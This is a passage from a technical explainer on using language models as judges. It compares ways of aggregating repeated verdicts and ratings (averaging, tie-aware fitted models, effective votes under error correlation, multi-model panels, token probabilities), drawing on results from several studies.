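- **Blending.** Each response's score was a weighted mix of the two averages, with more weight on GPT-5.4 as mini's ratings became more spread out.
- **Variable sampling.** The spread in mini's ratings determined how many times GPT-5.4 rated the response.

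None of the more complicated methods beat simple averaging at a similar cost. Replacing some scores but not others rarely changed which of the four responses came first. Blending reached 83.2% on the data used to tune it but 80.2% on about 340 held-out test items, where it was no more accurate than eight GPT-5.4 ratings and cost more. Variable sampling, limited to an average of two GPT-5.4 ratings per response, reached 74.9% at 1.6 times the baseline cost, while eight mini ratings reached 79.2% at 1.2 times. With so few test items, the margins of error are 4 to 5 points, but nothing in the results favours the more complicated methods.

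One reason is that spread was a poor predictor of which picks were wrong, with an AUROC of only about 0.60. If a judge misreads a response the same way eight times, its scores show no spread. Another likely reason is that the methods chose a model separately for each response. If mini tends to give higher scores than GPT-5.4, a response that keeps its mini score has an unfair advantage over one that gets a GPT-5.4 score. Sending all four responses to the same model would avoid this, but spread would still be a poor predictor of mistakes.

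### When the judge can say better, worse or tied

A judge can compare two responses and state a preference instead of rating each one separately. In *Distribution-Calibrated Inference Time Compute for Thinking LLM-as-a-Judge*, Dadkhahi, Trabelsi and colleagues (2025) let the judge answer that A is better, that B is better, or that they are tied. Allowing ties reduced the judge's bias towards the first option. On translation pairs that people had called equal, Gemini 2.5 Flash favoured the first translation by a margin of 14.5% when it had to choose, but by 3.1% when it could declare a tie.

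The experiments tested three models that reason before answering, on pairs from RewardBench 2 and on human-rated translations. For each pair, the models gave half their verdicts with A shown first and half with B first. Accuracy was measured by mean absolute error, with a preference for B scored as −1, a tie as 0 and a preference for A as +1. Choosing the wrong response therefore counts as an error of 2, while confusing a tie with a preference counts as 1.

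Dadkhahi and colleagues compared majority voting, the obvious way to combine the verdicts, with a small statistical model fitted to the vote counts. The table shows the errors for Gemini 2.5 Flash, where lower is better. The last column gives the error of a judge that always answers "tie", calculated from the published share of true ties.

| Task | Majority, 4 votes | Majority, 12 votes | Fitted model, 4 votes | Fitted model, 12 votes | Always "tie" |
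|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 0.615 | 0.647 | 0.487 | 0.451 | 0.467 |
| Focus | 0.394 | 0.403 | 0.332 | 0.287 | 0.505 |
| Mathematics | 0.360 | 0.384 | 0.306 | 0.285 | 0.502 |
| Precise instructions | 0.498 | 0.552 | 0.451 | 0.414 | 0.500 |
| Safety | 0.373 | 0.402 | 0.319 | 0.285 | 0.502 |
| Chinese to English | 0.549 | 0.527 | 0.506 | 0.497 | 0.817 |

On the five RewardBench 2 tasks shown, going from 4 to 12 votes made the majority verdict worse and the fitted model better. A likely explanation is that votes split evenly less often as more are added, so the majority vote declares fewer ties, although about half of these pairs are labelled as ties. On factuality, the majority vote declared a tie for only about 6% of pairs, while 53% were labelled as ties.

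More votes make a majority verdict steadier. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, a single verdict matched the majority verdict from 50 trials 86.6% of the time, and it took 11 trials to reach 95%. But on factuality, the steadier verdict was also less accurate.

### How the fitted model reads the votes

Suppose *A* of the *K* votes prefer the first response, *B* prefer the second and *T* are ties. The model first computes two numbers:

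$$s = \tfrac{1}{2}\ln\frac{A+1}{B+1}, \qquad t = \ln\frac{T+1}{K+1}$$

The first measures how far one response leads the other, and the second rises with the share of tie votes. The added ones keep both numbers finite when a count is zero. The model then gives each of the three outcomes a weight, and divides each weight by their sum to get a probability:

$$w_A = e^{\beta s}, \qquad w_B = e^{-\beta s}, \qquad w_{\text{tie}} = \nu\, e^{\gamma t}$$

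Labelled pairs determine the three parameters. A larger *β* makes a lead in votes count more, a larger *ν* makes ties more likely regardless of the votes, and *γ* controls how much the judge's tie votes matter.

Finally, the model gives the answer with the lowest expected error. Answering A has an error of 2 if the truth is B and 1 if it is a tie, so its expected error is 2P(B) + P(tie). The expected error of answering "tie" is P(A) + P(B). Answering A is therefore better than answering "tie" only when P(A) is greater than P(B) + P(tie), which means P(A) is above one half. The same holds for B, so the model answers "tie" if neither P(A) nor P(B) is above one half.

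For example, suppose 12 votes split 8 for A, 3 for B and 1 tie. A majority vote picks A. With Dadkhahi and colleagues' average fitted parameters for Chinese-to-English translation (*β* = 0.87, *ν* = 0.47, *γ* = 0.56), the probabilities are 62% for A, 31% for B and 7% for a tie, so the model also predicts A. With the average parameters for precise instructions (1.19, 14.3 and 0.52), the same votes give 21%, 8% and 71%, so the model predicts a tie. Those parameters were fitted to a task where many pairs are labelled as ties even when the judge's votes lean one way.

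To fit the parameters, Dadkhahi and colleagues couldn't easily minimize the mean absolute error itself, because it stays flat until a small change in a parameter tips some pair from one answer to another. They instead minimized a smooth score that compares the predicted probabilities with the true label *y*:

$$\left[P(B) - \mathbf{1}\{y = B\}\right]^2 + \left[P(B) + P(\text{tie}) - \mathbf{1}\{y = B \text{ or tie}\}\right]^2$$

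For the translation example, this penalty is 0.24 if A was really better, 0.48 if the pair was tied and 0.87 if B was better. Like the mean absolute error, it is larger for a complete reversal than for a missed tie.

### What the fitted model gives up

Since *β* is always positive, the model never ranks the response with fewer votes higher. It can only change how large a lead a response needs to win, so it works much like moving the threshold on a vote share.

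On factuality, the fitted model called ties much more readily than the majority vote did. With 12 samples, it called 75% of the pairs labelled as ties correctly, compared with 8% for the majority vote. But when one response was better, the fitted model picked it only about a third of the time, compared with about 80% for the majority vote, and called most of the other pairs ties. Its error was 0.451, barely below the 0.467 for always answering "tie". With four samples, it did slightly worse than always answering "tie".

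A publisher choosing between two drafts may therefore prefer the majority vote, despite its larger error on this measure. The labels also deserve some scepticism, because Dadkhahi and colleagues made many of the "ties" by pairing two rejected responses, and one bad response can still be better than another. The fitted model's advantage is more convincing on the other tasks, where it comfortably beats constant guessing, and on translations, where the labels come from people. On the Chinese-to-English set, the researchers compared the model with each of eight human raters, using the other raters' majority as the right answer. The model agreed with that majority more often than four of the eight raters did when it had two votes per pair, and more often than seven did when it had twelve.

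Fitting three parameters takes little data. Dadkhahi and colleagues generally used 5% of each dataset, or about 50 to 100 labelled pairs. The error fell sharply as the number of labelled pairs rose from 20 to between 60 and 80, and changed by less than 0.002 beyond about 100. Even 20 pairs were enough to beat the majority vote by a wide margin on the two tasks the researchers examined most closely.

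However, the parameters don't always carry over to a new task. Those fitted to Chinese-to-English translations worked well for English to German, but the reverse usually increased the error, and the factuality parameters transferred poorly to the other RewardBench 2 tasks. Changing the prompt's wording can matter as much as changing the task. Across three versions of the same translation prompt, Gemini 2.5 Flash's rate of tie votes ranged from 12.4% to 37.6%. Editing the judge's prompt will therefore probably require labeling a few dozen pairs and fitting the model again.

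## When do more samples stop helping?

Averaging reduces the part of a judge's error that varies between runs, but not the part that repeats, such as the misread unit of measurement in the earlier example. More samples stop helping once most of the remaining error is the kind that repeats.

The error correlation, ρ, is the correlation between a judge's errors in two answers about the same item. It measures how much of the error repeats from run to run. At ρ = 0, an error on one run makes an error on the next no more likely. At ρ = 1, the judge always repeats its first answer.

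### What an extra vote is worth

Take the sound manuals as a group, with an average yes-rate of $\bar{p}$. Their vote shares differ partly by chance and partly because the judge finds some manuals more suspicious than others. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) gives the variance of an average of correlated votes, which splits into those two parts:

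$$\bar{p}(1-\bar{p})\,\frac{1+(K-1)\rho}{K} \;=\; \bar{p}(1-\bar{p})\,\rho \;+\; \frac{\bar{p}(1-\bar{p})(1-\rho)}{K}$$

Extra answers shrink only the last term, the random part. With an average yes-rate of 0.6 and ρ = 0.5, the repeated part stays at 0.12 no matter how many times the publisher asks. The random part is also 0.12 with one answer, but it falls to 0.024 with five and 0.006 with twenty.

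The effective number of votes is the number of independent votes that would have the same variance:

$$K_{\text{eff}} = \frac{K}{1+(K-1)\rho}$$

As the number of answers *K* grows, the equivalent number of independent votes approaches 1/ρ, where ρ is the correlation between answers. At ρ = 0.5, five answers are equivalent to 1.67 independent votes and twenty to 1.90, and the limit is 2. Reaching 90% of the limit takes about 9(1 − ρ)/ρ answers, which is nine at ρ = 0.5 and four at ρ = 0.7. At ρ = 0.95, a single answer already exceeds 90% of the limit.

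The publisher can estimate ρ by asking the judge about some labelled documents twice. Two answers about the same document disagree with probability $2\bar{p}(1-\bar{p})(1-\rho)$. For sound manuals with an average yes-rate of 0.6, independent answers would disagree 48% of the time. If the judge's answers disagree only 12% of the time, ρ is 1 − 0.12/0.48 = 0.75. Separate estimates for flawed and sound documents are best, because a good judge says yes more often to flawed ones, and pooling the two groups would count that useful difference as correlation.

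### From correlation to accuracy

The variance alone doesn't determine how often a majority vote is right. For that, one also needs to know how the judge's chance of being right varies from item to item. The beta-binomial model assumes, as Iyengar does for yes-rates, that this chance, *q*, follows a beta distribution across items. If the judge's average accuracy is *a*, the two parameters of the distribution are

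$$\alpha = a s, \qquad \beta = (1-a)s, \qquad s = \frac{1}{\rho} - 1$$

A small ρ makes *s* large, and the values of *q* then cluster around *a*. As ρ approaches 1, *s* approaches 0 and the values of *q* pile up at 0 and 1, so the judge is almost always right on some items and almost always wrong on the others. *Diversity Combining for Multi-Path LLM Reasoning* (2026) gives the resulting chance of exactly *k* right answers out of *K*, where *B* is the beta function:

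$$P(k \text{ right}) = \binom{K}{k}\,\frac{B(k+\alpha,\;K-k+\beta)}{B(\alpha,\beta)}$$

Adding this up over every *k* above *K*/2 gives the accuracy of the majority. Suppose a judge is right 80% of the time and ρ is 0.5. Then *s* = 1, α = 0.8 and β = 0.2. The chance that all three votes are right is 0.672, and the chance that exactly two are right is 0.144, so the majority of three is right 81.6% of the time. Three independent votes would reach 89.6%. Even an unlimited number of votes from this judge would reach only about 83%.

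The same model works for yes-rates. The following table applies it to the trigger-happy judge from the earlier worked example, which says yes to 90% of flawed documents and 60% of sound ones on average. With one answer, its AUROC is 0.65 whatever the value of ρ. (These are calculations, not measurements.)

| Error correlation ρ | Effective votes from five answers | AUROC with five answers |
|---|---|---|
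| 0 | 5.00 | 0.865 |
| 0.50 | 1.67 | 0.740 |
| 0.70 | 1.32 | 0.704 |
| 0.95 | 1.04 | 0.659 |

Correlation between answers does the most harm when the rule for flagging a document is strict. A rule that requires five yeses out of five flags 7.8% of the sound documents when the answers are independent, but 34% when ρ = 0.5.

The effective number of votes slightly understates how much extra samples help when the aim is to rank documents. At ρ = 0.5, going from five answers to twenty adds only 0.23 effective votes, but it raises the AUROC from 0.740 to 0.784 because the extra answers separate some of the documents that had five yeses out of five. This is still a modest gain for fifteen more calls; with independent answers, twenty calls gave an AUROC of 0.989.

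### How correlated repeated answers are

*When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* measured ρ for juries made of one model sampled several times at temperature 0.7. The judges picked the better response in each of LLMBar's 419 deliberately tricky pairs. ρ ranged from 0.944 to 0.972 across four sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3, and from 0.664 to 0.706 across MiniMax's models. By the formula above, five votes were worth about 1.02 to 1.05 independent votes for Qwen3 and about 1.3 to 1.4 for MiniMax. Unlimited votes would be worth at most 1.06 independent votes for Qwen3 and 1.5 for MiniMax.

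For the smallest model, Qwen3-1.7B, accuracy was 0.463 with one vote, 0.475 with three and 0.482 with five, a gain of about eight right answers on 419 pairs. The gain may not come from voting, because the one-vote score matches the model's score on its own at temperature 0.1, while the extra votes ran at 0.7. Since the model did worse than a coin flip, five independent votes should have lowered its accuracy to about 0.43. Its accuracy barely moved, which also suggests that the votes were correlated.

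Across these juries, predictions that assumed independent votes were typically off by 0.078 on LLMBar and 0.093 on PandaLM, another set of response pairs. The beta-binomial model cut those errors to 0.008 and 0.004. The comparison shows that the independence assumption fails badly, but it is weaker evidence for the beta-binomial model, because the researchers estimated ρ from the same votes, and when ρ is near 1 a forecast of "no change" would do almost as well.

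Yes/no verdicts give a wider range of correlations. Zhang and Martinez (2025), in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, had seven open models decide whether an answer to a reasoning question was correct, ten times per answer at temperature 0.7. They used three prompts, including one that withheld the reference answer. On a set with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, ρ ranged from 0.50 to 0.93, so ten verdicts were worth between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ones. The correlation had no clear relation to model size. With the standard prompt, a model with 1 billion parameters had the highest correlation, and one with 26 billion had the second highest.

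For that smallest model, using ten verdicts instead of one raised the AUROC for detection from 0.546 to 0.559. The first figure follows from the model's acceptance rates, since it accepted right answers only 9.2 percentage points more often than wrong ones. Zhang and Martinez report the second for a score based on all ten verdicts.

The judge was also asked to rate each question's difficulty, to see whether the ratings explained which items it kept getting wrong. In four of the six models that could be compared, the ratings accounted for less than 15% of the excess variation, so they are evidently a poor guide to a judge's repeated errors.

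Qwen3-1.7B appears in both studies, with a ρ of at least 0.944 in one and 0.503 in the other, at the same temperature. The tasks and prompts differed, and so did the calculation, since Zhang and Martinez treated right and wrong answers separately. Whatever explains the gap, a model's published ρ is not much use to a publisher with a different question. The publisher would do better to ask the model that question twice about each of a few hundred documents.

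A judge with a low ρ isn't necessarily accurate. In the yes/no study, ten verdicts from Qwen3-1.7B were worth 1.81 independent ones, while ten from Qwen3-32B were worth only 1.34. Yet a single verdict was right about 78% of the time for the smaller model and 93% for the larger one. The effective number of votes measures how much averaging helps relative to a single verdict from the same judge, and it can be high for an inaccurate judge because that judge may have a lot of random error to remove.

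### How many votes settle a verdict?

*The Coin Flip Judge?* instead examined how many votes it takes to find out what a judge usually says. Two small OpenAI models compared a pair of responses for each of 29 tasks, 50 times per task. On average, 13.6% of the verdicts went against the majority for their task. The median was only 4% for one model and 6% for the other, so the disagreement was concentrated in some of the tasks.

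The 11 trials needed to match the judge's own 50-trial majority with 95% probability are an average too. For the 14 tasks with few flips, three trials were enough. For the other 15, it took 15 trials to reach 90%, and 50 were not enough for 95%. (The paper's abstract gives 15 trials for the difficult tasks without saying that this buys only 90%.)

Near-even splits take many more votes to resolve. If a judge prefers one response 90% of the time, a majority of three votes will show that preference with 97% probability. If it prefers one response 55% of the time, reaching even 95% takes about 270 votes. A publisher who uses the vote share as the score doesn't need those extra votes, because a document with a yes-rate near one half can keep a score near one half and fall above or below the threshold accordingly.

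These trial counts don't concern accuracy. The study had no human labels, and both responses in each pair were good, with average ratings of 9.3 and 9.4 out of 10. The data show only that, on a 100-question benchmark with one verdict per question, about 14 verdicts would differ from the same judge's majority verdict, which could itself be wrong. The study nevertheless describes such a benchmark as containing 13.6 "incorrect outcomes".

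In the study's other tests, rewording the prompt without changing its meaning altered the majority in 5 of 20 cases, and the two models' majorities disagreed on 7 of the 29 tasks. Eleven votes can establish one judge's usual verdict under one wording, but a different wording or judge might still give the opposite answer.

### Why agreement with itself is not correctness

A highly repeatable judge can still be among the least accurate, since a judge that always picks the first response would have perfect repeatability. *Reliability without Validity* tested 16 judges for repeatability at temperature 0, and Qwen 3 8B scored highest, at 0.992 out of 1. When it saw pairs in both orders, it favored one position about 69% of the time, compared with 50% for an unbiased judge. On JudgeBench, a set of response pairs with objectively correct answers, its agreement with the labels was 0.289 on a scale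 where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and only two of the 21 judges tested there did worse.

A repeatable judge can also be accurate, though. Gemini 3.1 Pro was nearly as consistent, at 0.978 on JudgeBench, and its agreement with the labels was 0.841. Repeatability therefore isn't much help in telling accurate judges from inaccurate ones.

In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), LLaMA-3-8B gave the same rating on repeated runs 97.3% of the time, compared with 92.3% for Qwen2.5-7B, but LLaMA's ratings agreed less with human ratings. The gap in agreement was largest in mathematics, where the correlation with human ratings was 0.026 for LLaMA and 0.506 for Qwen. Averaging more of LLaMA's mathematics ratings would give a very precise score, but that score would still have almost no relation to quality.

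*LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), an audit of essay scoring, varied the temperature to separate random variation in judges' scores from consistent bias. Across 11 judges, between 38% and 100% of the variation among repeated scores came from running them at 0.7 instead of 0. Each judge's average harshness hardly depended on temperature, shifting by at most 9 points in 1,000. The audit concludes that averaging repeated scores makes an estimate more precise but doesn't remove its bias.

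Stronger models can be more consistent without being more accurate. In Ding's test on graduate-level science questions, an average of 89% of GPT-4.1's answers matched its majority answer, compared with 82% for the smaller GPT-4.1-mini. But GPT-4.1's majority answers were right slightly less often, 48% of the time compared with 52% for mini. The 18 participants each wrote their own prompts, so the results also show whether different wording corrects a model's mistakes. On 28% of the questions, GPT-4.1 was confidently wrong for everyone who asked it that question, an average of two or three people per question.

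Finding repeated errors makes it possible to fix them. Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, had Claude Haiku 4.5 check 180 short answers against ten-point checklists, with the correct verdicts known in advance. The judge made 85 errors in 1,800 verdicts, nearly all by accepting points that were missing. It accepted 10.4% of missing points and rejected 0.1% of those that were present. Just 5 of the 130 checklist lines accounted for 25 of the errors. Someone with these figures can rewrite those five lines, which repeated sampling alone would not have identified. Zhu argues that repeated answers to one prompt measure only the randomness of sampling, and that learning about the judge itself requires correct labels or varied wording.

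### Do different models escape the limit?

If one judge repeats its errors, an obvious remedy is to poll several models. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine judges from seven developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. In the MNLI and SNLI tasks, the judges decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In AlphaNLI, they chose the better of two explanations. The label that 100 people chose most often counted as correct.

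On MNLI, the average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.391, so the same formula gives nine judges 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2 effective votes. Adding more similar judges could raise that to at most about 2.6. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (Li, Yu and Li, 2026) repeated the exercise with 32 models on the same three tasks.

| Task | Effective votes, 9 judges | Effective votes, 32 judges | Accuracy of the 9-judge majority | Best of the 9 judges alone |
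|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 2.18 | 1.97 | 72.0% | 71.8% |
| SNLI | 2.35 | 2.23 | 77.7% | 84.2% |
| AlphaNLI | 2.48 | 2.00 | 88.7% | 91.2% |

The larger panel was worth slightly less than the smaller one. This is possible because the two panels had different members and, judging by the published figures, the average correlation between members' errors was higher in the larger panel (0.43 to 0.49) than in the panel of nine (0.33 to 0.39).

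Some of the correlation could come from the tasks. Both studies deliberately included many items on which people disagree, and judges that share a reasonable minority reading are all marked wrong. But Kohli found that the panel was still worth only 2.67 votes on the 179 MNLI items where at least 80% of people agreed. On a test of choosing between two chatbot responses, it was worth 1.99.

Choosing judges from different companies didn't help much either. Errors were almost as correlated between developers (0.389) as within one (about 0.436), and the most correlated pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 0.603. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the average correlation to 0.456. When all nine judges chose the same MNLI label, it was wrong 9.1% of the time, whereas equally accurate independent judges would almost never have been unanimously wrong.

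The comparison with the best single judge is a little unfair to panels, because identifying the best judge requires labelled data. On MNLI, the nine judges averaged 67.5% accuracy, so the panel beat a judge picked at random by 4.5 points on average. The panel's two effective votes are also more than repeating one judge usually provides. On LLMBar, which is a different task, nine votes from one of the MiniMax judges would be worth about 1.4 effective votes, and nine from a Qwen3 judge about 1.05.

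The number of people a panel is worth also depends on its purpose. The 32 judges were worth between 2.3 and 3.75 randomly chosen people at matching the full spread of human opinion, not just the most popular label, and 4.2 to 6.5 people on a measure of how varied their errors were. Li, Yu and Li then looked for better panels of five or seven by starting with the most accurate judges and replacing one or two with weaker but less similar ones. This raised accuracy by 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points and the measure of variety by 25% to 56%. They chose and scored the panels on the same items, so the gain in accuracy on new items may be smaller.

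Mixing models seems to help more when the answers are open-ended. In *LLMs as a Jury* (2026), choosing solutions to reasoning problems by agreement among different models was correct more often than voting over one model's samples. The lead reached 20 points on the 2024 AIME mathematics contest and disappeared on benchmarks that were already nearly solved. Two models that make unrelated mistakes in a mathematics problem will probably reach different wrong answers, so agreement between them is good evidence that the answer is right. Agreement on a yes/no verdict is weaker evidence, because two wrong verdicts on the same question always match.

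### Why averaged ratings gained so much more

Taking five votes raised Qwen3-1.7B's accuracy by 1.9 points, while Lail and Markham raised GPT-5.4's by 9.8 points by averaging eight ratings. Much of the difference comes from ties. Lail and Markham's rule counted tied ratings as errors, so accuracy rose when averaging broke the ties. Five votes for one response or the other cannot tie, so voting could not improve accuracy in this way.

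Averaging ratings can also reveal differences that a majority vote hides. Two responses that both usually get a 7 can average 7.4 and 7.1, whereas a majority vote reduces the repeated answers to one verdict. The noise in a single rating can be larger than the difference between responses. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, repeated ratings of one response had a standard deviation of about 0.6 points, while the competing responses differed by only 0.19 to 0.36 points on average. Averaging eight ratings would cut that standard deviation to about 0.21.

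Temperature probably contributes something. Lail and Markham sampled at 1.0 and the Qwen3 juries at 0.7, and a higher temperature lowers ρ by adding random error. Averaging then looks more effective, partly because it removes error that the higher temperature added. The fair comparison is with the best single call, which may be one at temperature 0. For GPT-5.4 this makes little difference, because a single rating at temperature 0 was only 0.8 points more accurate than one at temperature 1.

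The benefit of more samples also depends on how consistent the judge's answers already are. Storf and colleagues' test of Gemini 2.5 Pro falls between the two extremes. By the earlier estimate, this judge always repeated itself on about a third to a half of the records. In that simple model, this share equals ρ, so Gemini's five answers were worth about 1.7 to 2.1 independent votes. That was enough to improve detection considerably, but a sixth or seventh answer would have added very little.

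## Can token probabilities replace repeated sampling?

If a judge answers "yes" or "no" straight away, one call that returns token probabilities can replace repeated sampling. At temperature 1, the probability that the model gives to "yes" as its next token is the score that the share of "yes" votes would approach as the number of calls grew. Repeated sampling is a slower way to estimate that number.

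A verdict can have several spellings, such as "yes" and "Yes", and a little probability usually goes to other words. Gulati and Wunder therefore use a normalised yes-probability. If *q*(*v*) is the probability of token *v*, and *Y* and *N* are the sets of tokens that mean yes and no, then

$$p_{\text{yes}} = \frac{\sum_{v \in Y} q(v)}{\sum_{v \in Y} q(v) + \sum_{v \in N} q(v)}$$

Suppose the model assigns a probability of 0.66 to "yes", 0.03 to "Yes", 0.30 to "no" and 0.01 to everything else. The normalised yes-probability is 0.69/0.99, or about 0.70. Sampling votes until the estimate of this probability had a standard deviation of 0.01 would take about 2,100 calls.

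The temperature hardly matters for ranking. If each verdict has a single token, sampling at temperature *T* divides the log-odds of "yes" by *T*:

$$\ln\frac{p_T}{1-p_T} = \frac{1}{T}\,\ln\frac{p_{\text{yes}}}{1-p_{\text{yes}}}$$

Any temperature above 0 divides every document's log-odds by the same positive number, which leaves the documents in the same order. Ranking by yes-probability therefore gives the same ranking as unlimited votes. Like unlimited voting, it can't correct the judge's repeated errors, so its accuracy has the same limit.

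### When nearly every probability is close to 0 or 1

Many judges assign so much probability to a one-token verdict that the normalised probability reaches the limit of numerical precision, and different answers get identical scores. When Gemma 3 judged 1,319 of its own answers in Gulati and Wunder's study, its yes-probabilities took only 144 distinct values, and the largest group of identical scores had 64 answers. These ties would have had little effect on a reviewer with time for only 5% of the answers, because only two answers were tied at that cutoff.

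*Memory Is a Derivation* (2026), a study of memory in long-running AI agents, ranks documents by the log-odds of "yes" instead of its probability. Log-odds give the same order as the exact probabilities but avoid ties caused by rounding. If the model gives "no" a probability of one in a billion for one document and one in ten billion for another, both yes-probabilities round to 1, but the log-odds are 20.7 and 23.0.

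In the study's audit of 153 judgments by Gemma and Qwen models, the losing verdict had a median probability of about one in ten billion, so no practical number of votes would turn it up. Log-odds can still rank such documents, but without labelled data it is doubtful whether such small differences in probability reflect anything about the documents. For Gemma and Llama, the researchers gave up on tuning a threshold and took the more likely verdict.

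### The expected rating

The same approach works for a judge that answers with a number. If *q*(*s*) is the probability of the token for rating *s*, the expected rating is

$$\text{expected rating} = \frac{\sum_s s\,q(s)}{\sum_s q(s)}$$

The expected rating is the average that repeated ratings at temperature 1 would approach. G-Eval estimated it with 20 samples per text. Unlike a yes-probability, the expected rating doesn't show how the judge's answers are spread. For example, a judge that answers 1 half the time and 3 half the time has an expected rating of 2, the same as a judge that always answers 2.

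Wang and colleagues compared the expected rating, or mean, with the most likely one. Four judges assessed pairs of responses from RewardBench and MT-Bench by rating each response alone, rating both together or stating a preference. The mean was more accurate in 92 of the 120 combinations of judge, format, prompt and test set. The table shows accuracy on RewardBench when the judges rated each response alone from 1 to 9.

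| Judge | No reasoning: most likely rating | No reasoning: mean | Written reasoning: most likely rating | Written reasoning: mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 84.0% | 88.0% | 85.1% | 87.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 72.2% | 79.3% | 69.6% | 72.7% |
| Mistral-7B | 62.7% | 72.1% | 60.4% | 63.8% |
| Prometheus-2-7B | 66.0% | 75.2% | 64.3% | 64.6% |

When GPT-4o judged without reasoning, nearly all of its gain came from ties. Its most likely ratings tied on 17% of pairs, and on those pairs the mean picked the better response 72% of the time. Since a tie earned half credit, breaking these ties should add 0.17 × (0.72 − 0.50), or 3.7 percentage points, out of a total gain of 4.0. The same calculation for Llama gives 6.7 of its 7.1 points. Unlike in Lail and Markham's test, breaking ties at random would have gained nothing on average, so the probabilities evidently held information about which response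 was better.

Using a longer scale did not work as well as taking the mean. When Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o rate from 1 to 99, its most likely ratings tied on 20% of pairs, slightly more often than on the shorter scale, and their accuracy fell to 81.7%. Taking the mean on the 1-to-99 scale gave 86.7% accuracy.

### Do newer judges show the same gain?

The GPT-4o version in that test dates from August 2024, and the other three judges are small models of a similar age. *JudgeMoE* (Liu, James and colleagues, 2026) later included newer models such as Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma 3 12B. Its six open judges rated summaries, dialogue, translations and other texts on five scales, from 1–3 up to 1–100. In most of the valid runs, the expected rating correlated better with human scores than the most likely rating did. The count omits runs where a judge gave every text the same score, so it probably misses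 some of the cases where the most likely rating did worst.

Liu and colleagues also trained a small model to combine the six judges' scores. Its average rank correlation with human scores was 0.263 when it was given only each judge's most likely rating, 0.310 with only the expected ratings, and 0.367 with both. So the finding has held up for newer small judges, but none of the six was a frontier model.

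*TrustJudge* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2025) measured consistency instead of accuracy. With Llama-3.1-70B as the judge, the share of pairs whose scores contradicted the judge's own direct comparison fell from 23.3% to 14.9% under the paper's method. The method also replaced a five-point scale with a finer one, so the improvement can't be attributed entirely to the use of probabilities. The formula also needs checking before reuse, because it applies an exponential to the probabilities before normalising them. Taken literally on a scale from 1 to 100, it gives 51.2 when the judge puts all its probability on 90, and 49.8 when the judge puts it all on 10. The order is still correct in this example, but a threshold chosen for ordinary ratings would be useless.

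### Information that the probabilities miss

Repeated sampling can only approximate the yes-probability, but a model's internal activity can contain more information than its output. When only 5% of the answers could be reviewed, a classifier that Gulati and Wunder trained on that activity caught 1.3 to 22.5 percentage points more of the errors than the yes-probability did, across all six combinations of model and dataset. The classifier needed thousands of answers already marked correct or incorrect.

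However, when the classifier was trained on one set of mathematics problems and applied to the other, it had a lower AUROC than the yes-probability in five of six cases. The numerical precision and the length limit for answers also changed, so the new problems may not be the only cause. The yes-probability needs no training and no access to the model's internals, so it is the safer choice for a publisher with few labels.

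Haldar, Cho and colleagues (2026) reached a similar result with Gemma 3 27B and Qwen 3.5 27B in *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report*. Classifiers trained on the judges' internal activity usually agreed with expert ratings of summaries better than the judges' scores did. However, those scores were expected ratings rounded to the nearest whole number, which discards most of what makes an expected rating useful. The largest gap was on fluency, where the judges' scores agreed with the experts less than expected by chance. The fluency prompt called for no formatting problems, and the summaries were all in lower case, so the judges may have marked nearly all of them down. A uniform shift would hurt agreement much more than AUROC.

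### When the first token is not the verdict

All of this assumes that the judge's first token is its answer. A judge that is about to write a sentence might give "yes" a probability of 0.02, "no" 0.01 and "The" 0.97. Normalising over "yes" and "no" would give "yes" a probability of 0.67, but nearly all sampled answers would begin with "The", and the verdicts they reach later might not favour "yes".

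Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *The First Token Is Not the Verdict*, measured how often judges fail to start their answer with a verdict. Five small open judges compared pairs of responses under a prompt that ended "Answer with exactly one character". Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-3.5-mini almost always complied. On 12% to 49% of JudgeBench pairs, three Qwen3 models with reasoning turned off failed to start with a verdict in at least one of the two presentation orders. Small changes to the prompt had a large effect. Qwen3-8B complied on 51% of pairs when it had to answer X or Y, but on 68% when it had to answer 1 or 2. It always complied on the simpler LLMBar pairs.

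When a judge did not start with a verdict, comparing the probabilities of the two verdict tokens gave a result that depended mostly on which response came first. On 924 such pairs, swapping the order of the responses changed which one this method favored 90% of the time, compared with 48% when the judge could finish writing. Accuracy differed by less than a point between the two methods in seven of ten tests, but only because the judges were close to guessing on those pairs with either method.

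A verdict in the first position isn't always final, either. Judges opened with one letter and ended with the other up to 5.5% of the time, depending on the model. Villuri and colleagues suggest reading the first token when it is a verdict and letting the judge write only when it isn't. In their tests, this avoided 85.5% of the writing.

A model may also write a numeric rating one digit at a time, so its first token may not contain the whole rating. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) describes a judge, Qwen2.5-72B, that scored text from 0 to 100. A check before scoring found that its first token was almost always a single digit, so an expected rating calculated from that token would have counted 85 as 8. The same can happen on a 1 to 10 scale, where a 10 that starts with the token "1" would count as the worst rating. A 1 to 9 scale avoids this because every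 rating is a single digit.

Collecting the tokens that mean "no" also takes care, because a simple search of Gemma 3's vocabulary for tokens beginning with "no" finds 765, including "not" and "November". Counting these extra tokens would have made little difference for Gulati and Wunder, since exact matching changed the AUROC by at most 0.0011. It could matter more for a judge that often starts its reply with a sentence instead of the verdict.

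### What changes when the judge reasons first

Once a judge writes out its reasoning, the probability of "yes" depends on what it has written. Let *r* be one possible line of reasoning, or trace, and let $p_r$ be the probability of "yes" after it. The yes-rate is the average over all possible traces, weighted by how likely each one is:

$$p = \sum_r P(r)\,p_r$$

A single call shows $p_r$ for only one trace. Suppose that in 60% of traces the judge recomputes a manual's load table, finds the error, and outputs yes with probability 0.98. In the other 40%, it doesn't check the table and outputs yes with probability 0.03. The overall yes-rate is 0.60, but a single call will return either 0.98 or 0.03.

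Reading the probabilities still helps a little when the publisher samples several traces. The variance of a single sampled verdict has two parts:

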